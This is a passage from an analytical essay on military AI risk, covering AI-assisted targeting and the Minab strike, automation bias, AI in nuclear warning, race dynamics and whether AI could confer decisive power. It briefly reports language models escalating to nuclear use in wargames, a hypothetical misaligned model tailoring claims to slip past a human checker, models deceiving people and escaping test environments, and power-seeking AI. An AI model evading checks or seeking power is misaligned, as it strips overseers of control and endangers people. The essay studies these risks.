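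More accurate AI can make human checks less effective. An operator whose system is wrong once in twenty times sees mistakes on every shift and stays alert. If the system is wrong once in 5,000 times, the operator may go months without seeing a mistake, and by then will be clicking "approve" out of habit. The more accurate system would make far fewer mistakes overall, but nearly all of them would get through, including any that an enemy had deliberately caused.

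### A thousand targets in a day

IST's respondents were most afraid that military AI would speed up operations beyond what commanders can follow. The war with Iran shows what that might look like. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds.

A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, and people still disagree about AI's role in it. According to *Newsweek*, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, describes how the military missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software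 was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Palantir denies that its software malfunctioned, while the officials mostly complain about how people used it. Software that correctly displays an old database entry is working as designed, even if the building in that entry has since become a school. Amodei's statement is also compatible with the officials' version, because a person can make the final decision about a target without having time to learn anything about it.

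AI may have made no difference at Minab. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used out-of-date maps and databases to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. An intelligence officer had questioned the target beforehand. Old data and an ignored warning were enough to cause that disaster at a time when planners picked targets by hand. Until the Pentagon publishes its investigation, outsiders can't tell whether Minab was a new kind of failure or the same kind as Belgrade.

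The pace of the strikes is a better reason to suspect that AI contributed, though that pace didn't make careless checking unavoidable. If a competent person needs half an hour to check whether a target still matches its database entry, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, which 21 checkers on duty around the clock could finish in a day. Planners had presumably chosen many of the targets before the war began, which would have left even more time. The US military can certainly afford that many checkers, but it may not have had them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is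 right, AI multiplied the number of targets after the military had lost the people who might have caught the errors.

### AI advice in nuclear warning

A mistaken strike on a school is a horror, but the war goes on much as before, whereas a false warning of nuclear attack might lead to a war that leaves no survivors. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

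Some invented numbers illustrate how much Petrov's decision depended on the situation. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In ordinary times, the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day might be one in a million, so an alarm is about 100 times as likely to be false as real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000. The same alarm is then ten times as likely to be real as false, and an officer who dismissed it would probably be ignoring a real attack.

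But crises also change how often the system is wrong. Both sides disperse their missiles, put aircraft on alert and jam each other's sensors, and an AI model trained on peacetime data may have had no examples of such conditions. If false alarms came on one day in 100, an alarm would once more be ten times as likely to be false as real, and the officer would have no way of knowing that the false alarm rate had risen.

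Forty-two of IST's respondents answered its optional questions about nuclear weapons, most of them specialists in defense or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 76 percent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, though that includes people who expected a good effect. Sixty-two percent placed erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, the same share named automation bias under time pressure, and 52 percent named the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its answer. Half thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits, while 21 percent saw such use as positive.

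The ranking shouldn't carry much weight. About 26 self-selected people gave their views on each of the two top risks, and everybody saw the options in the same order, which may have helped those near the top. Their written comments are more useful. They most feared an accidental war, started by a false warning or a misread signal. Several distinguished sharply between software whose steps an engineer can trace and language models. One respondent wrote of language models that "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out", which would be impossible during a missile alert. Some worried that a weaker nuclear state, afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike, would build an automatic retaliation system that then malfunctioned. Respondents also saw benefits, mostly in using AI to monitor compliance with arms control treaties.

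Politicians broadly share the respondents' view that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the agreement about launch decisions overshadows a harder problem. AI is also entering the sensors, conventional weapons and intelligence systems that shape what leaders believe is happening, and it may give them false confidence in those beliefs. A president could make the launch decision without AI but base it on wrong information from an AI system.

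Slovic and Lin argue that even accurate information wouldn't make leaders safe. In an experiment they describe, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States could win the war, but a nuclear strike on a major city would end it sooner and without further American deaths. In a group told that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. In another group, told that it would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent did. Support was only four points lower even though the death toll was twenty times as high. Slovic calls this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

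When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1 percent, so people can take the larger number seriously when they have something to compare it with. But support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, because killing 100,000 looked moderate by comparison.

The experiment involved no AI, and a survey participant is in a very different position from a president. Some participants may also have cared so little about Iranian lives that the number of them at stake hardly affected their choice. However, the side-by-side result is hard to explain away, and it suggests a concrete way AI could do harm without making an error. If a planning system offers a president five accurate options instead of two, and one of the five is monstrous, the second worst may look reasonable. In an earlier book chapter, Slovic and Lin warned that fast, intuitive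 reactions may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. More information arriving in the same few minutes leaves less time for slower thinking.

### Would anyone let AI decide?

The most publicized research gave AI a much larger role. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for use on or near the battlefield. No model gave in to its opponent, although attacks with larger, strategic weapons were rare.

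The study covered only 21 games, and newer versions have since replaced all three models. Because the models played only against one another, the study doesn't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. A model may also treat a nuclear exchange in a game as nothing more than a move. The result is a good reason not to ask a language model for advice in a nuclear crisis, but it isn't evidence that any government is about to do so.

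Peter W. Singer, who has written about robots and war for many years, thinks such studies have misled people. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Singer (2026) argues that every one of these scenarios needs a leader who either hands the decision to a machine or follows its advice. He doesn't believe any leader would do so. Opponents can still manipulate the input to AI systems, and there is no data on how to fight a nuclear war. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Above all, presidents and dictators think highly of their own judgment, and Singer doubts they would let a machine pick even a Supreme Court justice.

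He also argues that armed forces have no use for AI in this role. They need it in conventional war to find targets that move and hide, and then to check whether they hit them. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners mostly chose long ago. Singer compares conventional targeting to finding a needle in a moving haystack, and nuclear targeting to setting fire to a haystack sitting in a field. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's armed forces, none of which mentioned AI for nuclear decisions. The study is probably *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examined requests that the Chinese military published openly in 2023 and 2024. A secret nuclear project would be unlikely to appear among them.

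Singer's argument from vanity leaves out a strategic reason to delegate. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) contend that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An opponent may doubt that a leader would order a nuclear strike and invite one in return, but a machine that will fire automatically is harder to doubt. In their earlier survey experiments with members of the British Parliament and the British public, respondents thought automated nuclear threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous, but a frightened government with few weapons, the kind IST's nuclear respondents had in mind, might accept the danger.

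In the ship episode, which became public three months after Singer's essay, the commanders who sent up the aircraft were reading what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. Nothing in its format showed that AI was involved, so as far as anyone knows, they weren't deferring to a machine. The episode exposes another gap in the essay, because Singer assumes that leaders know when advice comes from AI and will distrust it accordingly.

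In fairness, the episode would not surprise Singer, because the second half of his essay is about how AI makes war between humans more likely, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. He counts AI's own errors among the causes of miscalculation, but thinks overconfident people may be worse. Before 1914 many generals believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favored whoever attacked first, and he sees a similar belief about AI today. On speed, he is most worried about hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to maneuver around sensors. He says they could cut the time to decide on a response from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. That figure may be too pessimistic for a country with good satellites, which can detect the heat of the launch even if they can't show where the weapon is going.

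A different kind of skeptic would ask how often intelligence reports were wrong before AI. Human analysts have always produced some false reports, and nobody has published how often AI-assisted reports are wrong compared with other reports. Sixty-one percent of IST's respondents counted intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the best military uses of AI. A system that compared every claim in a report with its source might have stopped the ship report before any aircraft took off. Although one close call doesn't show that AI makes intelligence worse overall, it does show that a chatbot's error can reach a boarding party unchecked, which is worth fixing whatever the overall error rate turns out to be.

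### Common ground with AI safety researchers

Much of this would be familiar to AI safety researchers, who study "scalable oversight", or how people can supervise AI when they can't check all of its work themselves. A commander with a thousand targets has that problem, and so does a mathematician with a proof of 17 million lines. The mathematician can use a proof checker, but the commander has no equivalent tool for checking that a building is still a barracks.

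The two groups also want some of the same remedies. Seventy-four percent of IST's respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic AI risks, a higher share than for any other measure. Several complained that the government can't test AI systems independently and has to rely on developers' claims about what the systems do. AI safety researchers have asked for outside testing for years, mainly because of other dangers.

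Worries about extinction and worries about ordinary failures came together most visibly in a contract dispute. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI. Anthropic's employees talk openly about human extinction, but the company objected to autonomous weapons largely because it thought today's models weren't reliable enough, a concern Patriot missile veterans would recognize. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming nuclear missile. A defense official described the answer from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called that account "patently false"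 and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

The remedies differ when the AI might be working against the check. A rule requiring a second analyst to read the source of every claim in a report would probably have caught the error about the ship, since the chatbot was not trying to hide anything. The rule would do much less against a misaligned model that chose its claims to get past the second analyst. Incidents during tests at AI laboratories in 2026 have made it harder to assume that such models are science fiction, but someone who does assume it can reasonably stop at the rule.

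### Does talk of extinction get in the way?

Some people who hold this view think that warnings about rogue AI do harm by drawing attention away from ordinary failures. The journalist Sam Biddle argues this most forcefully. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A wave of alarm followed. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) complains that the world was so transfixed by rogue AI that it barely noticed the incident with the Chinese ship ten days later. He also finds the stories about extinction vague about how a language model would kill everyone.

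Biddle's complaint is fair, but he then writes that the ship episode could itself have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the boarding would have had to start a fight that grew into a war, and then into a nuclear exchange that left no survivors anywhere. His story is at least as vague about those steps as the stories he criticizes are about theirs.

Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* criticizes the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war. It argues that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack risks bringing back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Leaders who think everything depends on one moment may pay little attention to damage that builds up slowly.

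The best available evidence suggests that talk of extinction doesn't crowd out concern about ordinary AI failures, at least among the public. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophes made participants more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the simplest version of Biddle's argument, though the experiments did not cover military AI, and a congressional committee can't hold hearings on two dangers as easily as an ordinary reader can worry about both.

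The response to CNN's story doesn't fit that version well either. Newspapers around the world carried the story, including The Straits Times, whose article moved directly from it to Coxon's resignation, and The Jerusalem Post, under the headline *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Slovic and Lin open their essay with Coxon and use the interest in his warning to draw attention to their own.

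Singer objects that billions of dollars have gone to research on existential risks from AI, and that funders favor the dramatic scenario of machines launching missiles over duller dangers. He doesn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. His own list of funders of studies on AI and nuclear war includes the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, all known for their concern about extinction. The Future of Life Institute also funded IST's survey, so some of the best evidence about ordinary failures exists because people who feared extinction paid for it.

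A more plausible reason that armed forces neglect these failures is that they are in a hurry. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A few months later an analyst had a chatbot that could search classified intercepts and write its own intelligence reports, and nobody had yet set a common standard for checking them.

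## The case within security studies for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously

A few scholars of war have concluded from their field's ideas about how states behave that AI could threaten everyone's survival. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, made the most ambitious case. He argued that once humanity can destroy itself, a government that looks after only its own country cannot keep that country safe. Sears finished his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2022 and died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, the day after presenting a paper on great-power rivalry and human survival at his discipline's main conference.

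### Sears's argument

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears argued that the available means of destruction determine which kinds of protection work. Stone walls kept medieval towns fairly safe until their enemies had cannon, and national armies protected countries until bombers and missiles could fly over them. Sears thought that national defense was also inadequate against the threats people now pose to themselves, including nuclear war, climate change and advanced AI. He counted a threat as existential if it could at least bring down civilization. This is looser than the usual definition because it includes collapses from which survivors might rebuild.

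Each state's survival therefore depends on what other states do, a condition Sears called survival interdependence. New Zealand has no nuclear weapons and no dispute with any country that has them, but smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could ruin its harvests. Its army could not protect it from that, or from an AI as dangerous as some researchers fear if a laboratory in California or Hangzhou lost control of one.

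Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, added that thinking in terms of national security can make such threats worse. A government that sees AI mainly as a weapon against a rival has reasons to build it faster, hide its safety problems and refuse inspections, which is reckless if the technology is a greater danger than the rival. Sears proposed a separate frame, existential security, in which the aim is to protect humankind.

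In his dissertation, which is summarized on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, Sears asked why governments so rarely act this way. His answer was that no world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide whether a shared threat gets emergency treatment. Within each of them, a narrative about the danger to humanity competes with one about the danger from the rival. Sears expected the narrative about the rival to win when the balance of power is unstable, when domestic groups that favor rivalry are influential, and when leaders fear the other side more than the technology.

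He examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits his theory well. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority had secure control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side trusted the other in the meantime, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

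In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. Of Sears's three cases, one is unfinished and this one counts as a success or a failure depending on how strictly one defines success. That is too little evidence to show which of his three conditions matters most, or whether he found the right three.

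### Few followers and some critics

Sears's work drew many citations, but few security scholars applied it to AI. In the essay *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026), a political scientist who served on Sears's dissertation committee, complains that almost nobody in the field asks how a threat to the whole species would affect world politics. He suspects that his colleagues distrust technology executives' warnings, and he thinks they are right to, but he considers the stakes too high to ignore the subject.

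Deterrence theory, the field's best theory, also fits AI badly. Gunitsky cites John Herz's 1957 argument that air power and nuclear weapons removed the hard shell that had once protected states. Every country became a hostage, and deterrence works because hostages behave carefully. A misaligned AI has no cities or people to lose, so a scholar who has spent twenty years on nuclear deterrence may have little to say about it. Gunitsky thinks colleagues who study how civilians control armies have more to say.

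Others have developed the framework for older dangers. For instance, Lewis-Jones (2025) applied it to nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*.

The most serious criticism came from people who share Sears's interest in extreme risks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who gets to speak for humanity. Emergency powers have always belonged to states, and the strongest states would probably decide what humanity needs. A country that bombed a rival's data center could call it self-defense on humanity's behalf. Hobson and Corry also ask whether national security is obsolete or whether we "only wish it to be so". Sears had acknowledged part of the problem, and Belfield quotes him admitting that his work was "guilty of papering-over difference" between peoples who might fear different things.

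This objection applies only to the proposed solution. It makes the problem itself more worrying, because it suggests that a government could present a bid for dominance as a rescue.

### How the bomb got locked in

Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham, who had earlier studied nuclear deterrence and large wars, took up Sears's question in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*. He asked how the world had adopted a technology that could destroy it, and why it never got rid of that technology.

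His answer, which he summarizes in a forum post called *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, is that people know too little to agree on controls early on, and by the time they know enough, the controls have become too costly. Students of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. In 1945 leading scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, and some people even called for world government, but people did not agree that the bomb threatened everybody. President Truman was only half persuaded that international control was needed, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had organized themselves around the weapon, and eliminating it had become costly and difficult.

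The second part explains why each generation then keeps the bomb. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far worse if they happen. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year. A president who serves four years gets four years of deterrence and faces a risk of about 4 percent. Over a century, the risk is 63 percent. The people now in charge get most of the benefits, while most of the expected harm falls on others, including people not yet born. The next president has the same incentive to keep the weapons.

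Rendall doesn't think voters are that calculating. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians believe nuclear war could well kill them, but most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. It seems distant to them, and they can't do anything about it.

Rendall thinks deterrence is bound to fail eventually, but that conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. If the risk began at 1 percent and halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18 percent. Hotlines, better sensors and arms control might lower the risk in this way, but they might not, and arms control has not been doing so lately.

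Rendall says only that the argument "possibly" extends to AI. He suspects that the work of aligning superintelligence might never be finished, or might not stay finished, whereas many people think that once somebody works out how to do it, everyone will be safe. If he is right, each more powerful model would be one more small gamble with a large and immediate reward. The early part of his scenario resembles 2026, when experts disagree about the threat while armies and a quarter of American businesses are building AI into their work.

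However, useful and fairly harmless technologies also get locked in; nobody could now abolish electric power, for example. Lock-in is therefore a reason to find out early whether AI is dangerous, but not evidence that it is.

Other scholars have also proposed alternatives to Rendall's account. Rabitz, of Vilnius University, explains a similar pattern without referring to security language. In this explanation, states can't agree on strict rules for a new technology because they don't know who will gain from it, and by the time they know, they depend on it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, blame the habits of a world of sovereign states, which incline officials to treat global threats as permanent conditions. If either explanation is right, warning leaders more vividly would achieve less than Sears hoped.

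### Three risks of an AI race

In October 2026 Rendall and two philosophers who work on AI safety, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, applied this thinking to the United States and China. They argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race to superintelligence would expose its participants to three dangers.

A country that enters an AI race may lose it. If winning is as valuable as enthusiasts think, a government that persuades its rival to compete risks the worst outcome it can imagine, which is the rival winning.

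The race could also cause a war. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so each side could believe it would win a fight. And if one side saw the other about to pull far ahead, it might consider striking first, as states have done before when they feared decline. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its software would be extremely risky. But most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where a crisis could start for other reasons and then get worse because of AI.

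The third danger is that the AI escapes human control and neither country wins, which wasn't a risk in earlier arms races. Racing leaves less time for safety work and encourages developers to keep their problems secret. It also makes everyone's safety depend on the least careful developer. Suppose five developers each have an unsafe system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgments are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will go ahead.

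Rendall and colleagues use neorealism, a theory of international relations, to explain why an AI might seek power. In this theory, states with very different aims all seek power because it helps with almost any aim and nobody else will guarantee their survival. An AI with almost any goal would have the same reasons. The comparison makes the idea less strange to scholars of international relations, but it proves little. Over centuries of war, states that neglected their own survival tended to disappear, leaving those that cared about it. Language models have no such history, although competition between developers could conceivably give them one.

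Their main recommendation, a modest one, is that governments do more safety research and share it with their rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone without authorization from using a nuclear weapon. The same logic should apply to superintelligence, since no country wants its rival to lose control of it. They prefer sharing research to a ban on superintelligence because they doubt that anyone could verify a ban, or that one would last once better methods let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

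The comparison between sharing AI safety research and sharing nuclear warhead locks is imperfect, because a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, while much alignment research makes AI more useful as well as safer. For example, training models on human ratings began partly as safety work, and it helped turn raw language models into products that people would pay for. A Pentagon official could reasonably object to sharing the next such method with Beijing.

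### Preparing without knowing

People closer to government tend to reach the subject with less theory. The best-known practitioners' version is RAND's list of five problems. Mitre drew on it for his Senate testimony, which opens by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million top computer programmers at the touch of a button. In brief, the five problems are:

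- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive edge
- a broader shift in the balance of power
- nonexperts who can build weapons of mass destruction
- AI that acts as an independent force in the world
- instability while countries race for all this

Mitre warned in a later talk that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, if the United States hurries to get the wonder weapon first, it adds to the instability.

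RAND considers AGI plausible enough to plan for, though nobody knows when it will come or what the world will look like afterward. It runs exercises in which officials practice responding to an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one series, in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through an emergency that was also a sign of larger changes to come. The Ottawa workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota described similarly concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years.

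Armies routinely plan for wars they consider unlikely, and the officer who writes such a plan needn't predict the war. The RAND position follows the same logic, which makes it hard to refute but also means it does little to settle how likely the risk is. Lindsay could accept a planning exercise on AGI as an inexpensive precaution and still put the odds at approximately zero.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, go further and say that the United States cannot preserve its security on its present course. They argue that defense planners assume science moves at a predictable speed, so that a weapon designed today will still make sense when it enters service. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, for example, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the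 class is meant to serve until late in the century. But AI has proved such forecasts wrong before. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions of the most complex proteins' structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that pace, biologists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached by about 2020.

They also list rogue AI as a possible new kind of enemy, one that might be impossible to deter, and point out that defense plans consider only human opponents. They rely on experiments by AI researchers for this. They say they know of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority.

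Lindsay's question about who profits also applies here. Generous and colleagues recommend a large new research effort at laboratories like their own and closer partnerships with AI companies. Pruet is also lead author on OpenAI's paper on international security. This doesn't make the submarine argument wrong, and that argument is the strongest part of the paper because it doesn't depend on AI going rogue.

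Retired officers have lent their names as well. Jack Shanahan, for example, co-wrote the foreword to the IST survey.

### What Chinese officials have written

Chinese official writing suggests that Americans are not alone in worrying about losing control of AI. A shared effort would be hopeless if they were. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the November LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

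Chinese agencies also expressed concern about AI safety around the time of the essay. Gunitsky notes that in September China's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping the closed environments where developers test them. On November 3 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. But that same week the minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, so both of the competing stories Sears describes appeared within one government in a week.

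An essay in a party journal shows what officials may safely say, and perhaps what some leaders want them to think about, but it doesn't bind anyone. China would also benefit if fear of catastrophe slowed the American companies that are ahead, so Beijing gives up little by issuing the warning. An action that required a greater sacrifice would be better evidence, such as a Chinese company holding back a model on safety grounds, or China allowing foreign inspectors into a data center.

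Rendall and colleagues argue that most of the talk about an AI race has come from the United States, and that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. As an example of such talk, they quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right, the United States could start a race by claiming that one is already under way.

### Where the evidence of danger comes from

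Almost all of this work is about what would follow if AI were a threat to everyone, with very little argument that AI is one. Sears compared AI to the atomic bomb as a danger that great powers had failed to treat as shared. By 1946 nobody could doubt that atomic bombs destroyed cities, but AI may turn out to be controllable. If it does, his theory has no failure to explain in AI's case, and governments were right to worry about one another.

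When Rendall and colleagues do argue for the danger, they rely mostly on AI specialists. They cite experiments in which models deceived people, the 2023 statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That figure doesn't measure how likely catastrophe is, because an AI that seeks power could still be weak or easy to stop.

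Security scholars can reasonably borrow technical judgments from other fields, as they do when they rely on physicists for the yield of a bomb. But AI specialists disagree about catastrophe and have nothing to measure that is comparable to a bomb's yield, which physicists agreed on after measuring it. A security scholar who takes the AI researchers' warning on trust adds little to its credibility. Treating the researchers and the scholars who cite them as separate sources would count the same evidence twice.

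James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, asked how anyone could usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give viruses as an example. The principle is correct, but the example is poor. People could see that smallpox was killing them long before they knew about viruses, whereas people have explained how superintelligence could cause harm before any such harm has occurred.

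Security studies contributes a forecast of how governments would behave. If AI is dangerous in the way its critics fear, rival states will probably notice late, suspect each other's warnings and find reasons to keep developing it. This forecast draws on evidence from outside computer science, and it should trouble anyone who expects governments to step in before serious harm occurs. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) offers people who doubt superintelligence a reason for concern, which is that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks.

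### The realist reply

Realists think rivalry between states is permanent. John Mearsheimer, writing in the Belfer Center's *International Security*, calls war the dominant feature of life in the international system and says that competition among the great powers is back "with a vengeance". On this view, no government will let a rival get ahead in order to avoid a danger that may not exist, because its survival would then depend on the rival's good faith.

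A hypothetical example shows how strong this reply is. Suppose a government thinks that losing control of AI would be 100 times as bad as falling behind its rival. If holding back would eliminate the risk of losing control, the government should hold back once it puts that risk above 1 percent. But if the rival continues anyway, holding back might reduce the risk by only a fifth, which raises the threshold to 5 percent. Most of the security specialists IST surveyed put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. With these numbers, a government that shared their estimate would race even if it cared about human survival as much as Sears did.

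The same arithmetic can be used to answer the realists, since a government that put the danger at 20 percent would hold back out of self-interest alone. It would give up even less by holding back if its rival believed the same and each could check on the other. Leaders' beliefs are one of the three conditions in Sears's theory, and beliefs can change. Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear testing in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they limited their missile defenses, in an agreement that Belfield thought a better example than the Biological Weapons Convention.

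Those precedents also show the limits of the answer. Both governments had tested the weapons and been badly frightened by them before they signed. They also gave up things they could manage without, since they went on testing underground and neither had a missile defense that worked well. A ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up something they value highly before they have seen what it does. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models would require them to give up much less, and a realist could support it for the same reason that a Cold War general could want Soviet warheads to have good locks.

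## Whether advanced AI could give one state decisive power

The realist case for racing rests on the assumption that falling behind in AI would be a disaster. That would be true if AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. A government that expects to gain such an advantage has good reason to race for it, and one that expects its rival to gain it may consider war. If no such advantage is possible, a country can fall behind in AI and survive, as many have with stealth aircraft.

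### The argument in five steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage. His main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but by his estimate the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could open a gap of that size between the United States and China within a few years. The *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues tells a similar story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models take over the work of improving themselves.

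For the story to end in dominance, five things have to happen:

1. One country gets ahead in AI.
2. AI starts doing AI research, which widens the lead.
3. The leader turns its better AI into cyberattacks and weapons.
4. These can stop rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons.
5. The rivals can't adapt in time.

If each step had a 70 percent chance (an invented figure) of following from the one before, all five would happen about 17 percent of the time. A skeptic can therefore find every step more likely than not and still reject the conclusion, though a 17 percent chance of one government dominating the world would be worth a great effort to prevent.

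The 2025 RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps and colleagues contains the most careful objections. Its contributors disagree with one another nearly as much as with Aschenbrenner.

### Getting ahead and staying ahead

Aschenbrenner himself doubts that the United States will stay ahead on its present course. He thinks China could build power plants and data centers faster, and could steal the algorithms because American companies guard them badly. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out a sophisticated government. He concludes that other states will not be far behind even if America leads.

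Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, go further and assume that no substantial gap will open between the major powers. They point to DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American limits on chip exports. That is reasonable evidence about the recent past, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does the research. Computing power could matter more then, and the United States has much more of it than China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that stricter export rules could give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The figure calls for some caution because Anthropic wants those rules and would gain from them.

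Automating research does not necessarily lengthen a lead. Suppose an American company automates its research and doubles its pace, and a Chinese company does the same three months later. The Chinese company then follows the same path and remains three months behind. The gap in capability is larger, because the companies now make as much progress in three months as they used to make in six. But the lead in time would grow only if the American company could improve faster at each stage than its rival, for example because it had more computers, or if it could keep the rival from automating at all.

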